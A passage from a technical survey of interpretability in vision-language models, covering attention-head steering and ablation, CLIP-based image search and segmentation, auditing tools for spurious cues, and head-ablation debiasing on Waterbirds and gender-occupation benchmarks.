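No selected set steered significantly better than its random controls. Nine of the 12 selected sets scored above the average of their controls, but individual random sets matched by layer scored from −0.34 to +0.84. If a study draws only one random set and it fails to steer, other random sets might still have steered.

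Necessity gave a much clearer result. The two sets from questions that name an object, with attention read from the question, lay 17.5 and 19.2 standard deviations above the average of 250 random sets. They were also the only two to pass a correction for testing 12 settings at once, though the others never had the chance. If $b$ of $R$ random sets score at least as high as the selected one, the p-value is

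$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

With 20 random sets, the p-value can't go below $1/21 \approx 0.048$, which is too high to remain significant after correcting for 12 tests. With 250, it can reach $1/251 \approx 0.004$. Five of the other sets also beat all 20 of their controls, so it would be wrong to conclude that only two sets matter.

These heads are also necessary only to a degree. Masking either of the two best sets lowered the probability of the correct choice from 0.995 to about 0.88, so the model could usually still answer. In a stricter test, Kadir and Sonntag hid either the correct photograph or another one from the heads and compared the results. The eight sets from question or answer tokens removed between 25% and 53% of the largest possible effect, while the four sets from the last token removed at most 1%.

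They also checked whether masking any 100 influential heads would have the same effect, and it did not. Masking the 100 heads with the most attention to image tokens gave a score of −0.002, and masking 400 random heads gave only 0.025. A head can evidently attend heavily to the image without the model depending on the information that head extracts, so attention alone is poor evidence of a visual role.

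The effect of the object-naming, question-based heads also appeared in two other Qwen models, at 0.054 and 0.029. The rule about the last token is less general, since one last-token set was also weakly necessary in Qwen2-VL-7B, and a last-token set in Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.223, about as high as the other sets.

### Why steering and necessity can disagree

Masking removes information that heads normally collect, while steering can make them collect information that they normally don't. A head that isn't necessary can therefore still influence the answer when steered. For example, if a head never attends to the image at the last token, masking it there changes nothing, but forcing it to attend to a photograph of a dog may still add information about dogs to the answer. Conversely, a head may find the region that matches a word in the question, so masking it harms performance, but steering it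 won't fully redirect the answer if other heads still have access to the whole image.

The strength of the steering probably also matters. Suppose a head gives 10% of its attention to the target region, 10% to the rest of the image and 80% to the text. Adding 3 to the region's attention scores and subtracting 3 from those of the rest of the image changes the shares to about 71%, 0.2% and 28%. Kadir and Sonntag used 10,000, the default in the published code for *Gaze Heads*. At that strength, all of the attention goes to the region, wherever it went before. Every steered head, selected or random, has the same pattern of attention over the regions, so the differences that the discovery score measured disappear.

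Their pilot experiment supports this explanation. At a strength of 3, the two most necessary sets had steering scores of 0.869 and 0.789, while their random controls averaged −0.103 and 0.204. The gaze heads from comics also beat all five of their controls. Five controls are too few to establish that selected heads steer better than random ones. But the main experiment shows that they steer no better only when steering is very strong, and the differences in the pilot are too large to assume the same is true of weaker steering.

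The new test doesn't overturn the 83.1% that Gandikota and Bau reported, because they steered descriptions of comic strips, while Kadir and Sonntag steered multiple-choice answers about grids of photographs. Gandikota and Bau also found that the exact steering strength made little difference in their task. But the new test does undermine the claim that the effect is specific to gaze heads, because a single random set can't support that claim. On a separate suite of tasks, the top 20 gaze heads scored 0.139 and a random set scored 0.102, or 73% of the effect.

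Necessity depends mainly on the tokens of the question and the answer options. When Kadir and Sonntag masked the best COCO set only at these tokens, the necessity score was 0.140, slightly higher than when they masked it everywhere. Masking it only at the last token gave a score of 0.000. The model probably compares each option with the image while processing that option, so by the last token it can pick the answer from the text it has already processed.

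### Selecting heads by their effect

The later work by Gandikota and colleagues, who include both researchers behind *Gaze Heads*, found a similar mechanism by a different method. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside a named shape. They then copied activations between two runs, choosing the images and questions so that each kind of copied information would lead to a different letter. If the activation held the finished answer, the model would give the letter from the other run, but if it held only a location, the model would give the letter at that location in its own image. The experiment can therefore show what information a head carries as well as whether the head affects the answer.

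The researchers found 16 "binding heads" in layers 15 to 21, which act at the word for the shape. Copying these heads' outputs from the other run made the model answer for that run's location in 85.9% of cases, compared with at most 0.1% for random heads from the same layers. Another 16 heads, mostly in layers 19 to 23, carry the location from that word to the position of the answer. When the researchers blocked these heads' attention to the text, the model kept its original answer in 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when they blocked random heads. Once the location reaches the answer position, gaze heads read the letter from the image.

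The binding heads worked the same way when the question identified the panel by colour. They match a description to a place whatever the property, so they aren't shape heads, even though patching them has a large effect on questions about shape. The path that information takes through the model also depends on the task. In the counting experiment, almost none of it passed through the question tokens, perhaps because every object was a dot and the model didn't have to find a particular one.

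Gandikota and colleagues report that heads chosen by their causal effect transfer the location better than heads chosen by attention, which agrees with Kadir and Sonntag's criticism of attention scores. The new experiments, which also use random heads from the same layers, don't settle the dispute about steering, because copying a head's activation from another run differs from forcing its attention onto a region.

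Kadir and Sonntag recommend that studies state the question, the images and the tokens used to find the heads. They also recommend varying the number of heads, and comparing each set with many random sets that match it in layer and in attention to the image. A claim that the heads are necessary also needs a comparison with heads chosen to cause general damage. *Head Pursuit* meets part of this standard by using ten layer-matched sets, but by the formula above, ten sets can't give a p-value below $1/11 \approx 0.09$.

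Finally, they recommend checking that the test questions require the image. On one task built from MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about pictures, Qwen3-VL-8B got 82.5% right with the real image and 85% with a blank grey one. On a test like that, even heads that are essential for reading the image could look unnecessary.

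## Using labelled components to search images, locate objects and find likely errors

Researchers can use labelled components to search for pictures, find the part of a picture that a text refers to, and identify pictures a model is likely to get wrong, all without changing the model. These uses don't require showing that the model needs a particular head, which is difficult. For example, researchers can search for pictures by colour using a head whose output varies with colour, even if the model would classify just as well without that head.

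### Searching by one property

An ordinary CLIP search compares whole image representations, which mix subject, colour, place and everything else. Gandelsman and colleagues compare two images by a single head's contributions instead:

$$s_{l,h}(I, I') = \langle c_{\text{head}}^{l,h}(I),\; c_{\text{head}}^{l,h}(I')\rangle$$

They compute this score between an example picture and every other image in a dataset, and return the images with the highest scores. For the same picture, a colour head returned images of black-and-white objects and a counting head images with two objects.

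The inner product depends on length as well as direction, which can distort the ranking. If a head outputs $(2,1)$ for the query, a candidate with the same output scores 5, but one with $(4,0)$ scores 8 and ranks higher. Cosine similarity would give them 1 and 0.89, ranking the identical output first.

Madasu and colleagues use cosine similarity in CLIP-InterpreT, a tool they built for exploring six CLIP models. The tool can also combine all the heads that share a label, which helps when several heads contribute colour information. Given a photograph of a tiger, the combined colour heads of a ViT-B/32 returned four images with similar oranges, blacks and greens. Given a photograph of the Taj Mahal, a single "style" head returned buildings with similar architecture, and another head returned structures against open sky.

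Neither formula removes the part of a head's output that is the same for every image. Writing the query's contribution as the average plus a deviation $d(I)$ gives

$$\langle c(I), c(I')\rangle = \langle d(I), c(I')\rangle + \langle c_{\text{avg}}, c(I')\rangle$$

The last term doesn't depend on the query, so it favours the same candidates in every search. Subtracting the average from the query's contribution would remove the term.

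The evidence for both search methods consists of examples. A better test would measure how often a counting head's neighbours contain the same number of objects as the query, and compare that rate with the rates for CLIP's full representation and for random heads.

### Locating what a text refers to

In the heatmap that comes from splitting CLIP's output by patch, the value at patch $i$ for a text $t$ is

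$$H_i(t) = \langle c_{\text{token}}^{i}(I),\; M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle$$

Some patches score high for almost any text, so Gandelsman and colleagues subtract the average heatmap over the descriptions of all ImageNet classes. Suppose two patches score 0.07 and 0.05 for "bus", and their averages over all classes are 0.02 and 0.05. Subtraction leaves 0.05 and 0, so only the first patch has a score specific to "bus". A threshold then divides the image into foreground and background.

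Subtracting one text's heatmap from another's shows which text each image patch matches better. CLIP-InterpreT makes this comparison, for example between "tornado" and "thunderstorm" in the same picture. It can also draw the heatmap of a single head.

In their later paper, Gandelsman and colleagues build a heatmap from neurons. They select the 200 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose second-order directions $r_n$ have the largest absolute dot product with the class name, and average their activations on each patch. They then rescale the averages to between 0 and 1 and count patches above 0.5 as foreground.

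The patch heatmap divides up the score that CLIP gives this image for this text, so it helps explain the score. The neuron heatmap shows where neurons related to the class are active, whether or not later heads pass on those neurons' output from those patches. Because the neuron heatmap ignores the sign, it also includes neurons that push the output away from the class. If such a neuron fires on grass, it makes the grass look more like part of the object.

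Both papers test their heatmaps on ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of 4,276 photographs with hand-drawn outlines of the main object. The table shows results for ViT-B/32. Mean IoU is the overlap ratio from Network Dissection, averaged over foreground and background.

| Method | Pixels classified correctly | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 67.3% | 39.3 |
| Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) | 68.9% | 49.1 |
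| Raw attention | 69.6% | 49.8 |
| Patch contributions | 76.5% | 58.1 |
| Neuron activations | 78.1% | 59.0 |

Patch contributions account for most of the improvement over earlier methods, and neurons add only 0.9 points. The 2023 paper reported a mean IoU of 54.5 for the patch method, so the set-up can affect the score more than the choice between patches and neurons. In the published examples, the neuron heatmaps cover more of each object, while the patch heatmaps concentrate on its most distinctive parts.

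Raw attention scores 49.8 without using the text. A method can therefore get a fair result by outlining whatever stands out in a photograph, so the benchmark only partly tests whether a heatmap finds the object named in the text. Pictures with two or more labelled objects would be a harder test.

These 2024 results compare ways of explaining one CLIP model, so they don't show how well zero-shot segmentation works in 2026. The comparison also left out systems built for segmentation, such as Lüddecke and Ecker's 2022 model, which segments images from text or image prompts. The heatmaps are more useful for checking which part of an image CLIP responded to than as an alternative to dedicated segmentation models.

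### Predicting which objects will mislead CLIP

If the same neurons respond to deer and to some unrelated object, adding that object to a picture of a dog might make CLIP answer "deer". Gandelsman and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure for finding misleading objects. They start with the direction from the true class to the wrong one,

$$v = M_{\text{text}}(\text{wrong}) - M_{\text{text}}(\text{true})$$

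and select the set $\mathcal{N}$ of 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 that matter most along it. Each neuron already has a list of words with weights $\gamma$. The score of word $j$ adds up its weights, multiplied by how strongly each neuron points toward the wrong class:

$$w_j = \sum_{n \in \mathcal{N}} \gamma_j^{n}\, \langle v, r_n\rangle$$

In an invented example with two neurons, the first has a dot product of 0.5 with $v$, and its weight for "heather" is 0.6. The second has a dot product of −0.2, and its weights are −0.5 for "heather" and 0.8 for "sofa". "Heather" scores $0.5 \times 0.6 + (-0.2) \times (-0.5) = 0.40$ and "sofa" scores $-0.2 \times 0.8 = -0.16$, so "heather" is the better candidate. The arbitrary sign of a neuron's direction $r_n$ doesn't affect the scores, because reversing $r_n$ reverses both the dot product and the weights.

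The researchers gave a language model the 25 highest-scoring words, excluding synonyms of the wrong class, and it wrote image descriptions that included the true class and as many of the words as possible. An image generator made 100 pictures from ten of the descriptions. The researchers then removed by hand any picture that showed the wrong class or lacked the true one, and repeated the procedure three times. The table gives the average number of pictures per 100 that a classifier assigned to the wrong class when choosing between the two.

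| True class → wrong class | Random neurons | Words closest to $v$ | Indirect effects | Second-order effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog → deer | 0.3 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird → frog | 0.3 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship → automobile | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| Ship → truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Horse → automobile | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 5.3 |

On average over the five tasks, 9.7% of the method's pictures fooled the classifier, compared with 0.6% for random neurons and about 2% for each of the other baselines. The pictures for random neurons also contain several unrelated objects, so clutter alone does not explain the difference. The neurons' word lists therefore contain information about CLIP's mistakes. The advantage is least certain for birds and frogs, where the standard deviation over three runs was 4.5 percentage points, larger than the 3.0-point gap to the closest baseline.

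But most of the pictures didn't fool the classifier, so a shared neuron is a weak predictor of any particular mistake. Some pictures failed to fool it because of the procedure, since the language model may leave out a word and the image generator may not draw everything in the description. The 100 pictures also seem to include those removed by hand.

The experiment doesn't show that the shared neurons cause the mistakes, because the words could mislead CLIP through other components that encode the same associations. One could test this by removing the second-order effects of the selected neurons and checking whether the same pictures still fool CLIP. Someone looking for weaknesses before using a classifier may care less about the cause than about the list of candidates. Gandelsman and colleagues also produced pictures of stop signs that CLIP classified as yield signs, and they suggest fine-tuning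 on such images as a defence.

### Searching a whole model for unwanted cues

Auditing tools look for errors that nobody has specified in advance. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, use CLIP to make the neurons of another vision model searchable. For each neuron $k$ they collect the images that activate it most, crop them to the relevant part, and average their CLIP vectors into one vector $\vartheta_k$. A search for a text $t$ ranks neurons by

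$$\cos(M_{\text{text}}(t), \vartheta_k) - \cos(M_{\text{text}}(\varnothing), \vartheta_k)$$

where $\varnothing$ is an empty text. A separate method estimates how much each neuron contributes to a prediction. The user lists valid and unwanted concepts for a class, and the tool shows which of them the important neurons match. Neurons that match neither list need manual inspection. The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in August 2025, and Fraunhofer HHI, the institute that developed SemanticLens, offers a public demo.

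For the class "ox" in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the audit found neurons for palm trees, carts and Indian people, all of which often appear in the training photographs of oxen. To test whether these cues raise the model's "ox" score, the researchers generated pictures that contained them but no ox. With one cue at a time, the score separated real ox photographs from the generated pictures with an AUC above 0.98. With all three cues together, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the model's top five answers for more than half of the pictures. The cues raise the score, though usually not as much as an actual ox does.

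The researchers audited 26 other classes and found unwanted or background concepts in every one, such as snow for "shovel" and children for "screwdriver". This is less alarming than it sounds because they rate a neuron by its highest importance on any test image, so a cue that matters for only a few images can make a whole class look unreliable.

In a skin-cancer classifier, SemanticLens found neurons for red skin, plasters and rulers. Removing the 40 neurons with such labels barely reduced the model's sensitivity to these cues, while retraining it on images with artificial versions of the cues reduced it more. The labels helped reveal a real problem but didn't identify every component involved. The audit also found that red skin counted as evidence against melanoma, so adding red should have improved accuracy on images without melanoma, yet it still lowered accuracy on those images by over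 20% after the neurons were removed.

A related study audits CLIP itself. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's last layer and estimate how much each feature $j$ contributes to the similarity $y$ between an image and a text:

$$R_j \approx a_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

Here $a_j$ is the feature's activation, and the product approximates how much $y$ would fall if $a_j$ were zero. Removing features in order of this score lowered CLIP's output faster than five other orderings, including one based only on how closely each feature's direction matches the text.

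The method then records how much each feature normally contributes for real images of a class. If an image from outside the class gets a high score and a feature contributes more than three standard deviations above its average, the method flags that feature. For example, if a feature contributes 2% on average with a standard deviation of 0.5%, a contribution of 4% is four standard deviations above average, so the method would flag the feature.

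The researchers inspected the flagged features by hand and counted over 220 failure cases. These include words with two meanings ("crane" as a bird or a machine), compound names such as "Egyptian cat", text in the picture, and spurious cues. Some of these are problems with the class names, so a more detailed prompt can reduce them without changing the model.

The clearest confirmation comes from a melanoma classifier trained on the output of a medical CLIP model. Two influential features responded to red and pink tints in the background. When the researchers added red to the test images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other images rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. This pattern would be expected if the classifier treated redness as evidence against melanoma. After they retrained the classifier with random variation along the red feature's direction, adding red lowered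 melanoma accuracy by only 5.1 points.

The edited images establish this fault without relying on the feature's label. But the SemanticLens paper lists red skin among the artefacts that earlier researchers had reported, so the audit confirmed a known problem. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) uses links between features to find spurious cues automatically. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, it connects graffiti with freight cars and bird feeders with hummingbirds, but these pairs also match earlier findings. Rediscovering known faults is a sensible first test, but it doesn't show how many new ones a tool would find or how many of its warnings would be false.

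*NeurFlow* (2025) tests its warnings by masking the groups of neurons it identifies behind wrong predictions of "bee". The model then no longer predicts "bee", while masking random neurons changes almost nothing. Comparisons between models are harder to interpret. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) finds that CLIP's decisions generally have more plausible explanations than those of a ResNet or an older VGG network, but notes that the difference may come from how well its linear maps translate each model's activations into concepts.

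There is little evidence that these tools help people find faults. The SemanticLens paper's studies, with more than 218 participants, tested whether its scores for clarity and similarity agree with human judgement. They did, with correlations above 0.74, but the participants did not have to find errors in a model. People are still needed to decide which discovered concepts are artefacts, as *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) points out.

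People may not be good at that decision. In an experiment reported in *When more precision is worse* (2026), participants saw concept-based explanations of an AI's decisions, some of which suggested that the AI had used the background of the scene. Those suggestions seemed to make no difference to how participants judged the AI. To test an auditing tool directly, researchers could plant known faults in several models and compare how many faults people find with and without the tool.

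## Switching off heads to reduce reliance on background and gender

Audits can show that a model relies on a misleading cue, such as the background of a photograph. Researchers have tried to reduce this reliance in CLIP by switching off the attention heads that respond to the cue. They test this mainly on Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures.

### The four groups in Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds in 2019 by placing photographed birds on new backgrounds. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Both kinds appear on water and on land, which gives four groups, two with a matching background and two with a misleading one. Misleading backgrounds are rare in the training images, where waterbirds on land make up 2% according to *SegDebias* (2025), but they appear in half of the 5,794 test images. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where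 the model does worst, so a model that relies only on the background scores close to zero.

Zero-shot CLIP doesn't train on these pictures, so its reliance on backgrounds must come from its original training. The reliance is strong. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) finds that in every group, background patches rank above the bird in similarity to the text.

### Ablating the heads labelled as location heads

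Gandelsman and colleagues went through the TextSpan labels by hand, marked every head that seemed to encode a geographic location or a kind of place, and mean-ablated those heads' direct effects. For comparison, they ablated ten random heads, repeated this five times, and reported the best result. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Model | Unaltered | Best of five random sets | Location heads | Total gain | Gain beyond random |
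|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6 | 52.3 | 57.5 | 11.9 | 5.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7 | 57.7 | 72.9 | 25.2 | 15.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2 | 37.0 | 43.3 | 6.1 | 6.3 |

By this comparison, the labels account for about 60% of the gain on ViT-L, 44% on ViT-B, and all of the small gain on ViT-H. These are probably underestimates, because an average random set would have done worse than the best of five. A random set may also contain a location head by chance, or a head that does harm for some other reason. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) found that removing a single "detrimental" head from CLIP can raise its image-retrieval recall by up to 1.2%. But with only five random sets, the p-value can't be below 1/6, and the paper that tested these sets doesn't describe matching them to the location heads by layer.

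The accuracy in each group is better evidence. The table shows it before and after the ablation.

| Group | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 86.1 → 80.5 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 69.8 → 62.3 |
| Waterbirds on land | 63.5 → 81.6 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 37.2 → 43.3 |
| Landbirds on water | 45.6 → 57.5 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 71.0 → 87.9 |
| Landbirds on land | 96.1 → 94.3 | 94.8 → 94.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |

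Ablating the heads raised accuracy in both groups with misleading backgrounds in all three models, as expected if the heads carried information about the background. If the ablation had only made CLIP answer "landbird" more often, accuracy would have risen for landbirds and fallen for waterbirds.

Worst-group accuracy also understates the effect on ViT-H. The accuracy gap between landbirds on land and landbirds on water fell from 25.4 points to 10.1, so the model relies much less on the background. Its worst-group accuracy is still low because it misclassifies too many waterbirds as landbirds, even on water.

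### Locate-Then-Correct

To avoid reading labels by hand, Yeo and colleagues chose heads by a calculation in *Debiasing CLIP*, which the ICML 2026 conference lists as *Locate then Correct*. Their method, Locate-Then-Correct (LTC), starts from each head's direct push toward a class $y$ and away from the alternative $\bar{y}$:

$$V_{(y)}^{l,h} = \langle c_{\text{head}}^{l,h},\, M_{\text{text}}(y)\rangle - \langle c_{\text{head}}^{l,h},\, M_{\text{text}}(\bar{y})\rangle$$

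The method then compares pictures that CLIP gets wrong with pictures that it gets right:

1. Take only the pictures with a misleading background, and split them into those that CLIP classifies wrongly ($NW$) and correctly ($NC$).
2. For each picture, find the head that pushes hardest toward CLIP's answer. Give it a score of 1 and every other head 0.
3. Average the scores within each set. This gives the share of pictures on which each head comes top, $V_{NW}$ and $V_{NC}$.
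4. Call a head spurious if $V_{NW} - V_{NC} > \gamma$, and a class head if $V_{NC} - V_{NW} > \gamma$. The threshold $\gamma$ is 1 divided by the number of heads that come top at least once.

(The paper defines the push toward the correct class in both sets. For the wrongly classified pictures the total is then negative, and rescaling it to 1 reverses the signs, which amounts to measuring the push toward CLIP's answer.)

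The reasoning is that when the background is misleading, a correct answer probably comes from heads that recognise the bird, and a wrong one from heads that follow the background. LTC mean-ablates the spurious heads. It then strengthens the class heads by adding

$$c \;\rightarrow\; c + u\,\frac{\langle c, u\rangle}{\langle u, u\rangle}$$

where $u$ is the difference between the text vectors for two contrasting features, such as GPT-4o's descriptions of how waterbirds and landbirds differ. Yeo and colleagues call this knowledge injection, but it only doubles what the head already writes along $u$.

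Suppose CLIP misclassifies a landbird on water as a waterbird. Head A contributes −0.06 to the margin for "landbird", head B +0.03 and head C −0.01, for a total of −0.04. Across ten such errors, A contributes most to CLIP's answer seven times, B once and C twice. Across ten correct answers, A contributes most once, B seven times and C twice. Subtracting each head's share of the correct answers from its share of the errors gives 0.6 for A, −0.6 for B and 0 for C. With $\gamma$ set to 1/3, A is spurious, B is a class head, and C is neither. If A's average contribution is zero, ablating A raises the margin to +0.02, and CLIP classifies the image correctly. If B's contribution lies entirely along $u$, doubling it raises the margin further to +0.05.

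The same edit can also cause errors. Suppose a landbird on land is partly hidden, so that A contributes +0.06, B contributes −0.02 and C contributes nothing. The edit changes the margin from +0.04 to −0.04, so the model misclassifies the bird.

### Results on birds and other animals

Yeo and colleagues compared LTC with hand-picked TextSpan heads and two methods that edit a whole representation. Roboshot uses a language model to list helpful and harmful concepts, then strengthens the helpful ones in the image vector and removes the harmful ones. Ortho-Cali adjusts the text vectors so that descriptions differing only in the cue have more similar vectors. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in percent.

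| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered CLIP | 49.7 / 72.1 | 44.5 / 72.3 | 50.3 / 69.5 |
| TextSpan heads ablated | 62.3 / 76.7 | 61.8 / 78.5 | 58.7 / 71.5 |
| Ortho-Cali | 68.1 / 73.3 | 73.3 / 78.6 | 18.1 / 41.9 |
| Roboshot | 57.5 / 63.0 | 70.5 / 79.0 | 60.7 / 71.6 |
| LTC | 73.3 / 74.6 | 74.6 / 84.1 | 71.3 / 74.9 |
| LTC, backgrounds guessed by CLIP | 61.8 / 72.0 | 75.5 / 84.0 | 73.7 / 77.4 |
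| LTC, ablation only | 62.5 / 75.6 | 51.8 / 75.0 | 60.5 / 72.1 |
| LTC, strengthening only | 67.3 / 73.9 | 72.9 / 83.0 | 69.7 / 75.0 |
| LTC on random heads | 36.9 / 72.6 | 15.2 / 57.6 | 43.1 / 54.4 |

LTC has the highest worst-group accuracy of these methods on every model, though Ortho-Cali comes within 1.3 points on ViT-L. Most of the gain comes from strengthening the class heads. Ablation alone scores about the same as the hand-picked heads on ViT-B and ViT-H, but ten points lower on ViT-L, where LTC ablates only one head.

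Editing random heads made CLIP worse, so LTC depends on choosing the right ones. But this control ablates some random heads and strengthens others, and strengthening a background head would do harm by itself. The control therefore doesn't show the effect of only ablating random heads.

Switching off the hand-picked heads also gave very different scores here than in the original experiment, with 61.8% instead of 72.9% on ViT-L and 58.7% instead of 43.3% on ViT-H. This is partly because the unaltered models scored differently too. Differences of ten points between papers are therefore weak evidence of which method is better.

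CounterAnimal is a harder test because CLIP has to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. It contains 45 kinds of animal in usual and unusual habitats, such as polar bears on snow and on grass. Using the spurious heads from Waterbirds, LTC raised accuracy in unusual habitats from 54.8% to 55.2% on ViT-B, from 66.1% to 66.3% on ViT-L, and from 72.7% to 73.8% on ViT-H. The other three methods lowered it on every model, by 0.3 to 6.1 points. On ViT-L, LTC's gain is only about 12 more correct pictures out of 5,926, so the large improvement on Waterbirds hardly carries over to natural photographs with many classes.

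### Occupation and gender

Yeo and colleagues tested gender bias with GenderBias-VL, a set of generated pictures of men and women in 177 occupations. For each picture, CLIP chooses between the correct occupation and one associated with the opposite gender, such as pilot and flight attendant. The bias is the difference in CLIP's accuracy between pictures of men and pictures of women. The table gives it in percentage points, first for the ten occupations where the unaltered model is most biased and then for all 177.

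| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered CLIP | 74.0 / 16.3 | 54.7 / 12.9 | 67.7 / 15.2 |
| TextSpan heads ablated | 42.2 / 11.0 | 42.7 / 10.2 | 57.8 / 12.7 |
| Ortho-Cali | 36.2 / 10.2 | 29.7 / 9.2 | 32.5 / 9.4 |
| Roboshot | 65.2 / 18.3 | 52.6 / 14.0 | 65.1 / 16.4 |
| LTC | 10.0 / 9.4 | 18.0 / 9.8 | 27.4 / 10.1 |
| LTC, ablation only | 43.9 / 10.9 | 43.7 / 10.7 | 59.5 / 12.4 |
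| LTC on random heads | 30.5 / 12.2 | 35.3 / 14.6 | 33.4 / 15.0 |

The last row makes the drop from 74.0 to 10.0 less impressive. Editing random heads also reduced bias in the worst ten occupations, by 53% to 85% as much as LTC did. Selecting the ten most extreme occupations makes this likely, because almost any change to the model will make some of them less extreme. Bias can also fall because the model gets worse at recognising both men and women. The figures for all occupations are a fairer test. Across these, LTC reduced bias by 3.1 to 6.9 points, while random edits reduced it by 4.1 points on ViT-B, hardly changed it on ViT-H, and increased it on ViT-L.

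In retrieval, CLIP finds pictures for an occupation, and the measure is how far the results favour one gender:

$$\text{MaxSkew@}K = \max_{g} \log \frac{r_{g,K}}{1/|G|}$$

Here $r_{g,K}$ is the share of the top $K$ pictures that show gender $g$, and $|G|$ is the number of genders (two). Equal shares give a score of 0. Scores are multiplied by 100, so 38.2 corresponds to about 73% of one gender and 17.2 to about 59%. The table shows results for the top ten pictures, again for the worst ten occupations and for all occupations.

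| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered CLIP | 38.2 / 29.9 | 40.5 / 27.1 | 36.1 / 28.3 |
| TextSpan heads ablated | 29.4 / 23.3 | 34.3 / 25.4 | 33.4 / 26.1 |
| Ortho-Cali | 39.3 / 25.7 | 36.8 / 25.8 | 33.1 / 22.7 |
| Roboshot | 38.3 / 30.1 | 40.0 / 29.1 | 35.4 / 28.3 |
| LTC | 17.2 / 21.9 | 20.4 / 21.4 | 24.5 / 22.6 |

Yeo and colleagues then ablated the same gender heads on FairFace, a set of real faces, and searched the set with phrases such as "a photo of a evil person". This test involves no class heads, so it measures the effect of ablation alone. The skew in the top 1,000 pictures fell from 31.3 to 16.8 on ViT-B, from 30.1 to 26.2 on ViT-L and from 13.3 to 12.0 on ViT-H. Ablating the hand-picked heads instead gave the same scores on ViT-B and ViT-L, and 13.9 on ViT-H. The effect of ablating the gender heads therefore carries over from generated pictures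 to real ones, but it is small outside ViT-B.

### The same gender head in a second study

Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, later studied 25,416 photographs of people in 42 occupations. They looked for heads in ViT-L/14 whose output is closer to a description of the person's gender or age than to a description of their occupation. Although their pictures and method differed from LTC's, they also selected head 4 of layer 23, whose TextSpan labels include "A photo of a woman" and "A photo of a man".

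The researchers measured bias with Cramér's $V$, which for two genders is $\sqrt{\chi^2/N}$. It is 0 if CLIP's predictions for an occupation have the same distribution for men and women, and 1 if the two distributions don't overlap. Mean-ablating four gender heads lowered the average $V$ from 0.381 to 0.362, while ablating ten random sets of heads from the same layers left it at 0.381 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002. Accuracy rose slightly with the gender heads ablated, from 64.30% to 64.72%. The comparison somewhat favours the selected heads, because the researchers chose them by trying 2,400 combinations of thresholds and keeping the one with the lowest $V$ on the same photographs, but did not select the random sets this way.

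The effect was largest for doctors. CLIP initially recognised 37.2% of male doctors and 13.4% of female doctors, and labelled 78.2% of the female doctors as nurses. Ablating head 4 of layer 23 alone raised accuracy for women to 26.3%, and ablating all four heads raised it to 29.6%, with hardly any change for men. But CLIP still labelled 55.3% of the female doctors as nurses, and its accuracy on actual nurses fell by 5.4 points. Yasser and colleagues therefore recommend ablation for diagnosing bias but not for removing it.

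The method worked less well for age. Ablating three selected heads lowered $V$ only from 0.224 to 0.222 and didn't help CLIP recognise older guards, the group with the largest age gap. Age may be spread over more heads than gender, or the texts used to find the heads may describe age poorly.

*Debiasing CLIP with Neural Interventions* (ECIR 2026) replaces the output of demographic heads with a typical output for a demographic group, as an alternative to setting it to zero. This could keep the output closer to what the model normally produces.

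### What the edit costs

To choose its heads, LTC needs pictures with known classes and backgrounds. If the backgrounds are unknown, CLIP can predict them. This works well on the larger models, but on ViT-B it lowers worst-group accuracy from 73.3% to 61.8%, slightly below what hand-picked heads achieve. For gender, using CLIP's predictions makes no difference, since 99% of them are correct. On ViT-B, it is also essential to search only pictures with misleading backgrounds. When Yeo and colleagues used all the pictures, LTC misidentified a spurious head as a class head and strengthened it, and worst-group accuracy fell to 15%. However, some models needed fewer than 50 pictures, so a small number of labels may be enough.

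Accuracy also falls on pictures where the background is helpful. In the experiment by Gandelsman and colleagues, accuracy on waterbirds on water fell by 1.0 to 7.5 points. The drop appears to be larger for LTC on ViT-B. LTC's average accuracy is 74.6% and no group is below 73.3%, so its accuracy on the half of the pictures with matching backgrounds can't be above 75.9%. In the 2024 measurements, the unaltered ViT-B got 86.1% and 96.1% right in the two groups with matching backgrounds.

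The published CounterAnimal results don't show whether an edit makes CLIP worse at recognising animals in their usual habitats, such as polar bears on snow. For a given model, each method's accuracy in unusual habitats and its reported gap always add up to the same number, such as 75.9% for ViT-B. The gap is therefore the unedited model's accuracy in usual habitats minus the edited model's accuracy in unusual ones.

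Debiasing methods that adjust the encoder itself can lower accuracy substantially. In *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026), debiasing every input reduced MaxSkew from 0.604 to 0.149 but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 70.41% to 53.98%, so the paper proposes debiasing only some inputs. LTC applies the same edit to every picture, but a user could restrict it to tasks where the cue is known to mislead the model.

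### Heads that carry the cue and the class together

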